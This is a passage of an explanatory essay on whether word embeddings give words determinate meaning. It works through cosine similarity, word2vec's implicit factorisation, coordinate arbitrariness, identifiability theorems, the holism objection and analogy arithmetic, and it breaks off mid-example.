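# Do embedding spaces give determinate semantic content? Learned vectors and the intension and extension of concepts

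## What is an embedding space, and what would determinate content be?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained computer model assigns to a word, a passage or an image. The vectors of one model, with the distances and directions among them, make up its embedding space. Engineers build these spaces so that words people use in similar ways get similar vectors, and every large language model (a system like ChatGPT, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) contains one. The arrangement clearly has something to do with meaning, since the vector for "cat" is near the one for "dog" and far from the one for "agreement". Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the arrangement also settles what "cat" means, so that the word is about cats and nothing else.

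### Words as points

The simplest embeddings are counts. Take an invented collection of text and count how often each of three words turns up within a few words of "vet" and within a few words of "engine":

| Word | Near "vet" | Near "engine" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 8 | 1 |
| dog | 7 | 4 |
| truck | 1 | 8 |

Each row is a vector with two dimensions, so each word is a point on a sheet of graph paper, with "cat" 8 across and 1 up. (Dogs in this collection ride in trucks a good deal.) The usual score of similarity between two words is cosine similarity: draw an arrow from the origin to each point and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. To compute it, multiply the two vectors dimension by dimension, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

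cos(cat, dog) = (8×7 + 1×4) / (√(8² + 1²) × √(7² + 4²)) = 60 / (√65 × √65) = 60/65 ≈ 0.92

The same calculation for "cat" and "truck" gives 16/65, or about 0.25. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Learned vectors can also have negative cosines, but count vectors can't, because counts are never negative. Dividing by the lengths keeps a word from getting a higher cosine just because it is common. If the collection had ten times as many sentences about cats, in the same proportions, "cat" would move to (80, 10) and its cosine with "dog" would not change.

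The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) compares words by how often they appear near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Information" has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

Working systems mostly use learned numbers in place of raw counts. Word2vec, the best-known early method, starts with random vectors and adjusts them until they predict well which words occur near each other. It produces between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, and the dimensions no longer have labels like "vet" and "engine". Jurafsky and Martin say these dimensions lack a clear interpretation, so one vector alone is hard to interpret. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, calls a single vector "just a bunch of numbers" and attributes any meaning it has to its relation to the other points. Claims that embeddings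 fix meaning are therefore nearly always claims about relations among vectors.

Word2vec gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, called a static embedding. This is awkward for a word like "mouse". The linguist Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, gives the examples "a mouse ran" and "a mouse broke". The static vector is the same in both, so it has to carry information about both the animal and the device. A contextual embedding is a vector that the model computes afresh for each occurrence of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how this works in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each token (a word or piece of a word) enters with a generic vector, which successive layers of the network refine using the surrounding tokens. A language model therefore has both kinds of embedding, with a static list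 at the bottom and contextual vectors above it. Talk of "the" vector for a word in such a model is loose, because after the first layer the word has a separate vector for each occurrence at each layer.

### Why use should have anything to do with meaning

The motivation for building embedding spaces is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin credit it to linguists of the 1950s, among them Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in the same contexts. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the hypothesis with the word "ongchoi". Suppose a reader who doesn't know the word sees ongchoi described as sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and sees its leaves mentioned with salty sauces. Having seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, the reader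 will guess correctly that ongchoi, also called water spinach, is a leafy green. The reader needs only text to make this guess, though it helps to know already what spinach is.

Firth's line "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" appears throughout the technical literature, generally with a citation of Harris. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette) reads both closely and finds two theories of meaning that differ in many ways. One confines itself to the internal workings of linguistic forms, while the other counts more than neighbouring words as a word's company. Neither Firth nor Harris is a safe authority for the view that meaning just is distribution. *Distributional Structure* (Harris 1954) begins by listing meaning and distribution, along with historical change and social intercourse, as separate respects in which a language might have structure.

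Boleda states the distributional hypothesis as a causal claim that similarity in meaning *results in* similarity of distribution. Researchers then infer in the opposite direction, from a word's contexts to a representation of its meaning. Inferring a cause from its effect can be very reliable, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash, but it doesn't show that the cause consists in the effect. If Boleda's direction is right, success at recovering meaning from text leaves open what gave the words their meaning in the first place.

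### Extension and intension

"Meaning" covers at least two things that logicians distinguish. *Two Dogmas* (Quine, 1951) defines the extension of a general term as the class of all entities of which the term is true, so the extension of "cat" is all the cats. Quine's examples "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension. If every animal with one organ has the other, the two phrases apply to exactly the same animals, but they still differ in meaning because hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it.

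The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) traces the modern form of this distinction to Gottlob Frege. "The morning star is the evening star" is true, because both names stand for Venus, but a competent speaker could fail to know it, and so the two names cannot be synonyms. Frege called the object that a name stands for its reference, and the way in which the name presents that object its sense. In 1947 Rudolf Carnap offered a cleaner replacement for sense, which he called intension. Two expressions share an intension exactly when their extensions match in every possible world, a possible world being a complete way things might have been. An intension is then a function that takes a possible world and returns a set of things. For Quine's pair:

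- heart(w) = the creatures in world w that have a heart
- kidney(w) = the creatures in world w that have a kidney
- heart(actual world) = kidney(actual world), if Quine's biology holds
- heart(w) ≠ kidney(w) for some other w, for instance one where an animal has a heart and cleans its blood with some quite different organ

An intension together with a world determines an extension, but you can't recover the intension from the extension alone. Someone with a perfect list of every creature with a heart could still be unable to tell which of the two phrases the list was for.

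Carnap later suggested that to know what a word means is to know its intension, the general conditions an object has to meet for the word to apply to it. A second usage, common outside philosophy, takes the intension to be something in a person's head. For Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, the intension of his concept "tiger" is the pattern of neurons that sorts what he sees into tigers and other things, and its extension is everything he calls a tiger. Suppose he calls a striped dog a tiger at dusk. The dog then belongs to the extension in the psychological usage, because he called it a tiger, but not in Carnap's, because it fails the conditions. Only Carnap's usage allows for applying a word wrongly, so it is the one that matters when asking what would make a use of a word correct.

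Intensions leave out part of meaning. Jurafsky and Martin point out that replacing "water" with "H2O" keeps a sentence true, but that "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide, and they count this difference of genre as part of the meaning. Counts of neighbouring words should pick up such differences easily. An embedding might capture them well and the condition of application badly, or the other way round, and a single score of "semantic similarity" could not tell the two cases apart.

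### Determinate, vague, ambiguous

Carnap's system also had a gap that helps to show what determinacy is. It spelled out no conditions for particular words, so nothing in it stopped a man from being both a bachelor and married in some possible world. In 1952 Carnap added what he called meaning postulates, stipulations about how the extensions of words relate to one another:

∀x (bachelor(x) ⊃ ¬married(x))

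In English, the postulate is that no bachelor is married. This secures the inference Carnap wanted, but it rules out only the interpretations on which the two words overlap. If "bachelor" applied to cats and "married" to dogs, the postulate would still be true, since no cat is a dog.

Content is determinate when the facts said to fix it rule out every interpretation but one. By that standard, the postulate alone does not give "bachelor" determinate content. The relations among a language model's vectors provide far more facts than one postulate does, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether the larger number helps.

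Millière and Buckner retell a standard example of the same problem from the philosophy of mind. A state in a frog's nervous system occurs when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is at least as plausibly FLY-OR-BEE as FLY. But if the content is FLY-OR-BEE, the frog makes no mistake when a bee triggers the state, so until something rules out that reading, there is no fact that the frog got anything wrong. The usual remedy is to appeal to what the state is *supposed* to respond to, given the history of selection that produced it. For a language model, the history that might play this role is its training.

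Vagueness is a different matter. "Tall" has borderline cases, people of whom neither "tall" nor "not tall" seems clearly right. But the competing ways of drawing the line for "tall" all agree about the clear cases, and they are all ways of drawing a line in height. FLY and FLY-OR-BEE disagree about a perfectly clear case, a bee in good light. (Some philosophers do treat vagueness as a kind of indeterminacy in extension. If so, it is a mild kind, and nobody blames embeddings for failing to say exactly where tallness starts when English speakers can't either.)

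An ambiguous word has several meanings, each of which may be determinate. "Mouse" can mean the rodent or the computer device, and the surrounding words normally show which. Contextual embeddings largely resolve this ambiguity by giving the two uses different vectors. But they do not solve the frog's problem, because separating the two uses does not explain what makes the rodent vectors about mice, and not about mice and voles together.

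### What has the content?

Arguments about meaning in language models often shift between three things that might have content: the internal vector, the word the model prints, and the intention behind a particular use of the word, if there is one. Boleda gives an example of how a word and an intention can differ even for humans. The English word "cat" applies to all cats, but when she says "The cat is sleeping" one afternoon in November 2025, she means Lola.

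The three can also occur separately. A printed page has meaningful words but no internal states that represent anything. The frog has no words, but it has an internal state that is plausibly about flies. Millière and Buckner therefore take the questions one at a time, and different evidence bears on each. For an internal state, they ask whether it carries information about some feature of the world and whether the network uses that information. The words a model prints might refer because they come, through the training text, from people who used them to refer, whatever the model's vectors are like. It is unclear whether a language model can form intentions. So a good argument that the output "Paris" refers to Paris does not show that any vector inside the model does, and an experiment on the vectors does not settle what the output means.

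The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes semantic theories, which state what words mean, from foundational theories, which state the facts that give words those meanings. For example, it is a semantic claim that "bachelor" expresses the concept of an adult unmarried male, and a foundational claim that it does so because of a history of social coordination among English speakers. Many philosophers call the study of such foundational facts metasemantics. An embedding might serve in either kind of theory. As a way of writing down meanings, it is an alternative to dictionaries and Carnap's functions, and it can be useful even if the meanings come from somewhere else. The foundational claim, that the relations among the vectors are themselves the facts that give a word or a vector its content, is much stronger.

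Critics sometimes say that embeddings are descriptive and not prescriptive, which can mean two things. The first is that an embedding records how people have used a word, including their mistakes, but supplies no correctness condition, which would settle whether a given use was right. If enough writers call whales fish, the vector for "whale" will move towards the vector for "fish", but whales still won't be fish. The second concerns words that commend, condemn or forbid. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce ratings, in a scheme that goes back to work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues in 1957, in which "courageous" gets 8.0 for pleasantness and "heartbreak" 2.5. Such a number describes an evaluation, but to call someone courageous is ordinarily to praise them, and it is not obvious that a number, or a few hundred numbers, could do that. The two complaints are independent. The first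 applies even to a word like "whale" that isn't evaluative, and a model could have a flawless rule for applying "cruel" while lacking whatever makes the word a condemnation.

### Two theses

The strong thesis is that relations among vectors suffice to fix meaning. Sahlgren (2008), in *The Distributional Hypothesis*, comes close to it in arguing that distributional representations constitute "full-blown accounts of linguistic meaning", given the assumptions of the distributional paradigm. Those assumptions matter because the thesis depends on what counts as meaning. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, describes a strong reading of the distributional hypothesis on which a word's meaning is the patterned way in which people use it, as opposed to its dictionary definition or the object it refers to. On that definition, the strong thesis is almost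 trivially true, at least where the vectors capture the pattern well. But one can still ask whether the pattern determines which things "cat" applies to and under what condition. The thesis that it does, which concerns extension and intension, can turn out false.

Schüle's position falls in between. He finds a real likeness between vector space and Frege's sense: both are public, both depend on context, and both can be had without a reference. He suggests that a text-only model might carry sense while lacking reference. Frege allowed this combination. "The least rapidly convergent series" has a sense but refers to nothing, because for any convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. But that phrase sets an entirely definite condition, which nothing meets, whereas a vector for "cat" that left open whether the word covers cats or something else would set no definite condition.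 And if sense is a way of determining reference, as Michael Dummett read Frege, then a space that captures the sense of "cat" should at least partly pick out the cats.

The weak thesis is that relations among vectors are evidence of meaning. In Arseniev-Koehler's version, a word's meaning, whatever that may be, correlates with the patterns of its use. She cites findings that cosine similarities in well-trained embeddings closely match human ratings of similarity. These findings support the weak thesis well but the strong thesis much less, since the match could be just as close if something outside the text had fixed what the words are about.

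## What do the training data fix in an embedding space, and what is arbitrary?

Both theses are about relations among vectors, so it matters which relations come from the text and which come from the training method. Word2vec is the best case to examine because its mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Telling real pairs from fake ones

Word2vec's best-known training method is skip-gram with negative sampling. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what it computes. The method goes like this:

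1. Slide a window along the text and, for each word w, list the pair (w, c) for every word c inside the window. With two places on each side, "the vet weighed the cat" yields the pairs (weighed, the), (weighed, vet), (weighed, the) and (weighed, cat) for the word "weighed".
2. Give every word two vectors, one for when it is the w of a pair and one for when it is the c, and fill them with random numbers.
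3. For each real pair, take the dot product w·c (multiply dimension by dimension and add). Turn it into a probability that the pair is real, using σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A large positive product gives a probability near 1, and a large negative product gives one near 0.
4. Make k fake pairs by keeping w and drawing contexts at random from the text, common words more often than rare ones.
5. Adjust the vectors slightly, so that the probability goes up for the real pair and down for the fakes. Move on to the next pair.

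In symbols, each real pair contributes the following quantity, which training tries to make as large as possible:

log σ(w·c) + k · E[log σ(−w·c′)]

Here c′ is a random context and E is the average over random draws. After training, engineers usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

No training step compares two word vectors with each other. If "cat" and "dog" end up close together, it is because both need high dot products with the same context vectors. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that the method gives similar words a high dot product with each other.

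### What the counts settle

The invented counts for "cat", "dog" and "truck" from the previous section, treated as the whole corpus, make 29 pairs. "Cat" is in 9 of them, "vet" is in 16, and both are in 8. If contexts were assigned at random, "cat" and "vet" would appear together in 9 × 16/29 pairs on average, or about 4.97.

Suppose k = 1, so there is one fake pair for every real one. Then (cat, vet) turns up 8 times as a real pair and about 4.97 times as a fake. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is the fraction of its occurrences that are real, 8/(8 + 4.97), or 0.62. The function σ returns 0.62 when its input is log(8/4.97) = 0.48 (natural logarithm), so the ideal dot product of the word vector for "cat" and the context vector for "vet" is 0.48.

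Levy and Goldberg derive the general result by differentiating the objective for each pair and setting the derivative to zero:

w·c = log( #(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ) − log k

#(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain each member, and |D| is the number of pairs altogether. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of w and c. It is zero if the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less. For "cat" and "engine" it is −1.40. Using more fakes takes the same constant off every product. With k = 5, for instance, the product for "cat" and "vet" falls from 0.48 to −1.13.

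Real word2vec vectors only approximate this. The derivation lets every product take its best value independently of the rest, and *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that this assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with 189,533 terms and at most 1,000 dimensions. Vectors that short generally cannot give every product its best value, and the objective weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones. With k = 1, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 per cent at 1,000. Pairs that never occur also cannot be fitted exactly, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the product of finite vectors is always finite.

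Still, the result makes clear what the text contributes. Once someone has chosen the corpus, the window and k, the counts of how often words occur together set a target for every word-context product.

### The same products with different angles

Now take two words with vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), and a context c = (2, 3). Multiply the second coordinate of each word vector by 10 and divide the second coordinate of the context vector by 10:

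| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| w₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| c | (2, 3) | (2, 0.3) |
| w₁·c | 2 | 2 |
| w₂·c | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine of w₁ and w₂ | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The products are the same in both versions, so the model computes the same probabilities, and no further text could favour one version over the other. But the two words look fairly similar in one version and almost unrelated in the other.

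The trick works for any invertible matrix A. Multiply every word vector by A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ, and the two cancel:

(Aw)·(A⁻ᵀc) = wᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀc = w·c

In the table, A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10, so it stretches the second coordinate of each word vector by a factor of 10. Such a stretch can change even the order of a word's neighbours. If we add a third word, w₃ = (0, 1), then w₂ has a cosine of 0.71 with both w₁ and w₃ before the stretch. Afterwards, its cosine is 0.995 with w₃ and 0.10 with w₁. Stretching the first coordinate instead would make w₁ the nearer word, so the objective alone doesn't determine which word is nearest to w₂.

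Some of the geometry is preserved. If A is a rotation, all angles and distances stay the same. Any invertible A keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, so two equal differences between word vectors stay equal, which matters for analogies. If a flat boundary separates the animal words from the vehicle words before the change, a flat boundary still separates them afterward. The products also stay the same, so one can compare "cat" with "dog" by comparing their rows of products, context by context. The text therefore fixes a kind of similarity between words, although someone still has to decide how much weight each context gets.

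None of this shows that meaning is indeterminate. The weather has a definite temperature even though the ratio between two readings depends on the scale. In Celsius, 20 is twice 10, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A defender of the strong thesis can likewise treat the two columns of the table as two notations for one space, and rest the thesis on what they have in common. The defender can't then appeal to cosines, because they differ between the columns.

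Even if a training method had exactly one solution, that wouldn't prove that its vectors have determinate content either. We can ask whether a frog's internal state is about flies or about flies and bees, and a similar question arises for the vector of "fly". The fact that only one such vector is possible doesn't answer it.

### What selects one version

In practice, training does settle on one version, often because of regularisation, a penalty that engineers add to the objective to discourage extreme solutions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two common penalties in recommender systems, which give vectors to users and to items such as films and use dot products to predict which items a user will choose. The algebra is the same as for words and contexts.

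One penalty applies to the product of the two tables of vectors. Stretching a dimension in one table and shrinking it by the same factor in the other changes neither the product nor the penalty, so the cosines can take almost any values. When there are as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero without changing the model's predictions.

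The other penalty applies to each table separately and discourages long vectors. This makes the solution unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique too. In the worked example above, the squared lengths of the three vectors add up to 16 before the stretch and about 106 after it, so the penalty favours the unstretched version. But short vectors are preferred because they tend to predict new data better than extreme ones, and this reason has nothing to do with which words are alike. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the best ones for semantic similarity.

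Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items, which they had sorted into five clusters so that the true similarities were known. Three permitted rescalings of one solution, and a fourth solution with the separate penalty, produced very different patterns of cosines from the same data. These results are all for linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, since different layers may have different penalties, but they do not test this.

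The word2vec objective above has no penalty term, so the choice depends on the optimiser, the procedure that makes the small adjustments. Levy and Goldberg observe that it treats word vectors and context vectors much alike. A short calculation shows that if the steps are very small, training changes WᵀW and CᵀC by the same amount, where W is the table of word vectors and C is the table of context vectors. The difference between WᵀW and CᵀC therefore stays constant. If the vectors start close to zero, the difference stays close to zero, which is the balance that the separate length penalty also favours. Word2vec's cosines are thus much less arbitrary than the objective alone would make them, though they depend on the optimiser as well as the text.

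Levy and Goldberg show that the choice matters. They also built word vectors directly from the table of mutual information by singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing a table into two smaller ones. The method yields scaling factors, which can go entirely into the word vectors or be split evenly between the word and context vectors. Both options give the same product, but the even split does much better on semantic tasks, including matching human ratings of similarity. Levy and Goldberg say the reason isn't theoretically clear.

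This slightly reduces the support for the weak thesis, since cosines match human ratings partly because researchers keep the versions whose cosines match. But this selection can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting one number could hardly produce agreement over hundreds of word pairs unless most of that agreement came from the text.

Cosines in language models also reflect how often a word occurs, not only what it means. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, examined contextual embeddings from BERT, an early Google language model. Compared with human judgements, the cosines understate how similar frequent words are to other words and to other occurrences of the same word, even after the researchers control for words with several senses. This differs from raw counts, where a word's frequency makes no difference to its cosines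 as long as the proportions stay the same.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model has the same freedom at its final layer. Suppose f(x) is the vector it computes from the text so far, x, and g(y) is the vector it stores for a candidate next token y. The probability of y after x is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). Replacing f with Af and g with A⁻ᵀg, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every probability the same.

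Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a kind of converse. If two models of this form, with the same number of dimensions, give exactly the same probabilities, then one invertible matrix turns all of one model's text vectors into the other's. Statisticians say that such representations are identifiable up to a linear map. The proof is short:

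- Take two tokens, a and b, and divide the probability of a after text x by the probability of b. The logarithm of this ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
- A second model with the same probabilities has the same ratio, so f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)), where the primes mark the second model.
- That is one linear equation for f′(x). If the vectors have M dimensions, M equations of this kind, with sufficiently varied pairs of tokens, determine f′(x) completely once f(x) is known.
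- The coefficients depend only on the token vectors, so the same matrix works for every text.

The requirement of varied tokens is mild. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with something like a thousand dimensions.

Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well two sets of vectors correlate after the best linear match between them. The final layers matched much better than three earlier layers. The four models don't have identical outputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the experiment suggests that something like its conclusion still holds.

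This result is more favourable to the strong thesis than the arbitrariness of cosine. A model's complete behaviour in predicting text fixes its final-layer vectors up to a change of coordinates, which preserves whatever a linear readout can recover from them. If two models' vectors differ only by such a change, they plausibly have the same content, if they have any, but the theorem does not determine what that content is.

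### Nearly the same predictions

No two separately trained models have exactly the same outputs, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when outputs are only close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have outputs as close as you like, by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while no linear map brings their vectors close together. This divergence compares two sets of probabilities and gives most weight to the likely outcomes.

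Suppose that two image classifiers are both almost certain that a photograph shows a cat. One gives "truck" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, and the other swaps these probabilities. The swap barely affects the divergence between their predictions. But the probabilities reflect which groups of vectors lie next to each other, so the two embedding spaces can have quite different layouts. Nielsen and colleagues build pairs of models by shuffling the groups and then lengthening the label vectors. As the length goes from 3 to 18, the divergence drops from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear match between the two spaces, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rises above 0.001.

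They found something similar in classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses, though the two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). This example is weaker than the proof because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which isn't small, and the vectors had only two dimensions, so the groups had little room. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

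*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, identifies a measure of closeness that does give a guarantee. The measure compares the scores f(x)·g(y) after centring them, so a difference between two tiny probabilities can count as much as a difference between two large ones. If this distance is small enough, the vectors must be close to a linear match. A small divergence also gives a guarantee if no probability falls below some floor τ, but the bound contains the factor 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million, and the guarantee is useful only if the divergence is extremely small.

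They tested the difference using distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". The data were pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one labelled attribute such as crest colour. Students trained on divergence matched or beat the teacher at naming the class, but a linear classifier trained to read the attribute from their vectors did only slightly better than chance. One group of students trained on the scores was 17 percentage points less accurate than the teacher on attributes and somewhat worse at naming the class. So two networks can assign the same class to a picture even if a linear classifier can recover crest colour from only one network's vectors.

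Ordinary language-model training minimises a Kullback–Leibler-type quantity, so the theory offers no useful guarantee for it. This does not establish that large language models actually diverge like this. The experiments used image classifiers and artificial data, with at most 50 dimensions, and the comparison of GPT-2 models suggests that language models do not diverge in this way.

These results all concern the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) presents what it describes as the first general-purpose result for internal representations. Its guarantee depends on how much the later layers of the network stretch or shrink small differences.

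### New text, new seed, and the objection from holism

Changing the training text changes the counts, and changing the random seed (the number that determines the starting vectors and the random draws) changes the learned vectors even when the text stays the same. This connects embeddings with an old dispute about meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to the other words in the language. If a word's meaning consists in the relations between its vector and the others, then holism is true.

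In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed an objection to holism, the view that what a word means for a speaker depends on its relations to everything else in that speaker's language. No two people have quite the same vocabulary or use every word alike. If holism is true, then no two people mean the same thing by "know" or any other word, and it is hard to see how anyone communicates. The same argument applies to two embedding models, and to one model before and after it is trained on new text.

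Fodor and Lepore argue that the holist can't simply say that people need only similar meanings. Two points are close or far apart only relative to some set of dimensions, so the holist first has to say which dimensions count and what makes them the same for two speakers. Their immediate target was the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had modelled mental content as positions in a space of neural activity. Churchland answered in 1998 that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions, using a method from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. Researchers show two networks the same stimuli, measure the distance between every pair of points the stimuli produce within each network, and check whether the two lists of distances correlate. The networks can have different numbers of neurons because the method compares only these distances.

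In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) make a related reply for word embeddings. They distinguish absolute instability, a change in a word's coordinates, from differential instability, a change in its position relative to other words. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. Rotating a space changes the words' coordinates but keeps their relative positions, so researchers comparing embeddings trained on text from different decades first rotate one space to fit the other as closely as possible.

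Grindrod and colleagues tested how much relative positions move by building count vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then adding a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. All the listed cosines for "know" changed, but only slightly (its cosine with "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528), and its nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. The neighbours of "glass" changed a great deal, from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". Stein uses the word twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café.

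Grindrod and colleagues then trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and again with the 21 million words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed. "Atomism" went from 9 occurrences to 671, yet kept seven of its ten nearest neighbours. Word2vec is partly random, so some of the remaining change may be due to the random seed. A second run on the unchanged Wikipedia text would have helped to separate this from the effect of the added text. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge the randomness and advise treating the results with caution. They also cite a 2018 study by Maria Antoniak and David Mimno, who found that larger corpora tend to give more stable embeddings.

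I think this answers the objection as far as communication goes, but it relies on neighbour lists, which the matrix A can change.

Stretching a dimension gives it more weight, so Fodor and Lepore's question about which dimensions count becomes a question about how much each one counts. This matters little when comparing two runs of the same method, because the optimiser stretches the dimensions in roughly the same way each time. Two different methods, or two people, may weight them differently. Roeder and colleagues instead require only a linear match, but that is a weak requirement unless there are many more words than dimensions. In 300 dimensions, for example, a linear map can carry any 300 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any other 300.

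Both replies also require a way to pair the points before comparing them. Churchland pairs them by stimulus, and Grindrod and colleagues pair them by spelling, matching "know" in one corpus with "know" in the other.

A word's neighbours can also be stable without determining its meaning. The words that remained neighbours of "atomism" with the new text include "hermeneutics", "marxian", "literalism" and "teleological". A reader could learn from this fairly stable list that atomism is some sort of doctrine, but not that it has anything to do with atoms.

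Grindrod and colleagues also consider the objection that they need to explain how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. One of their answers is that success comes in degrees. In their example, a host asks whether a guest likes peas, the guest says yes, and the host serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes. As they note, the host and guest differ over the extension of the word. Under the similarity measure, the two could have the same hundred nearest neighbours for "peas" and still disagree about which things on the plate are peas.

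## How far do nearness, directions and vector arithmetic track meaning?

A word's nearest neighbours often include words that apply to none of the same things, such as its opposite. Nearness and the differences between vectors still reflect meaning to some extent, but each kind of relation needs its own test.

### Why "hot" is near "cold"

"Hot" and "cold" tend to lie close together in an embedding space, and so do "Monday" and "Tuesday". The distributional hypothesis predicts this, because opposites turn up in mostly the same sentences. Water, weather and coffee can all be hot or cold, and whatever people arrange for Monday they could usually have arranged for Tuesday. With some invented counts, an opposite can even come out nearer than a near-synonym:

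| Word | Near "water" | Near "weather" | Near "burn" | Near "shiver" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| cold | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| scalding | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

cos(hot, cold) = (6×6 + 6×6) / (9 × 9) = 72/81 ≈ 0.89

cos(hot, scalding) = (6×4 + 3×3) / (9 × 5) = 33/45 ≈ 0.73

People talk about scalding water but hardly ever about scalding weather, and this lowers the similarity of "scalding" to "hot" more than being the opposite of "hot" lowers the similarity of "cold". The counts in the columns for "burn" and "shiver" do differ between "hot" and "cold", and a classifier that used only those columns would separate the two words easily. But cosine adds up all the columns, and here the ones the two words share far outweigh the rest.

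No day is both a Monday and a Tuesday, so the extensions of "Monday" and "Tuesday" share no members. A high cosine between the two words' vectors is a sign that the words are incompatible answers to the same question (which day is it?), but we can't infer that they apply to the same things.

Other neighbours are related without being alike. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, built a benchmark to distinguish similarity from relatedness. Earlier benchmarks, such as WordSim-353 and MEN, gave high scores to pairs that are merely related. In SimLex-999, "Freud" and "psychology" get a low score because a person and an academic discipline are not much alike. According to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), about 50 people rated each of the 999 pairs on a scale from 0 to 7, and the correlation between raters was 0.67. This kind of agreement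 is a natural upper limit for how closely a model can be expected to match human ratings.

Automatic methods had already reached or passed the human ceiling on earlier benchmarks, but the best models of 2014 fell well below it on SimLex-999. We can infer little about current models from that gap, but it qualifies the finding that cosines match human ratings, which is the main support for the weak thesis. The match was much better when raters were allowed to count association as similarity.

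Cosine similarity is also symmetric. Varma (2019), in *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models*, recalls a well-known example from psychology, in which people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. No distance can reproduce this, because distance is the same in both directions. Varma also notes that "asteroid" goes with "belt" and "belt" goes with "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" are unrelated. This second problem mostly affects static embeddings, since a contextual model can give the two senses of "belt" different vectors.

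### King minus man plus woman

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed testing embedding spaces with analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The famous answer is "queen". The subtraction is meant to leave something like royalty, which is then combined with "woman".

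Here is a made-up space in which the dimensions have labels, unlike those of real learned vectors. The last dimension is for the bees, chess pieces and rock bands that also turn up around the word "queen":

| Word | Person | Royal | Male | Bees, chess and bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| king | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| queen | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

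king − man + woman = (4, 4, −1, 0)

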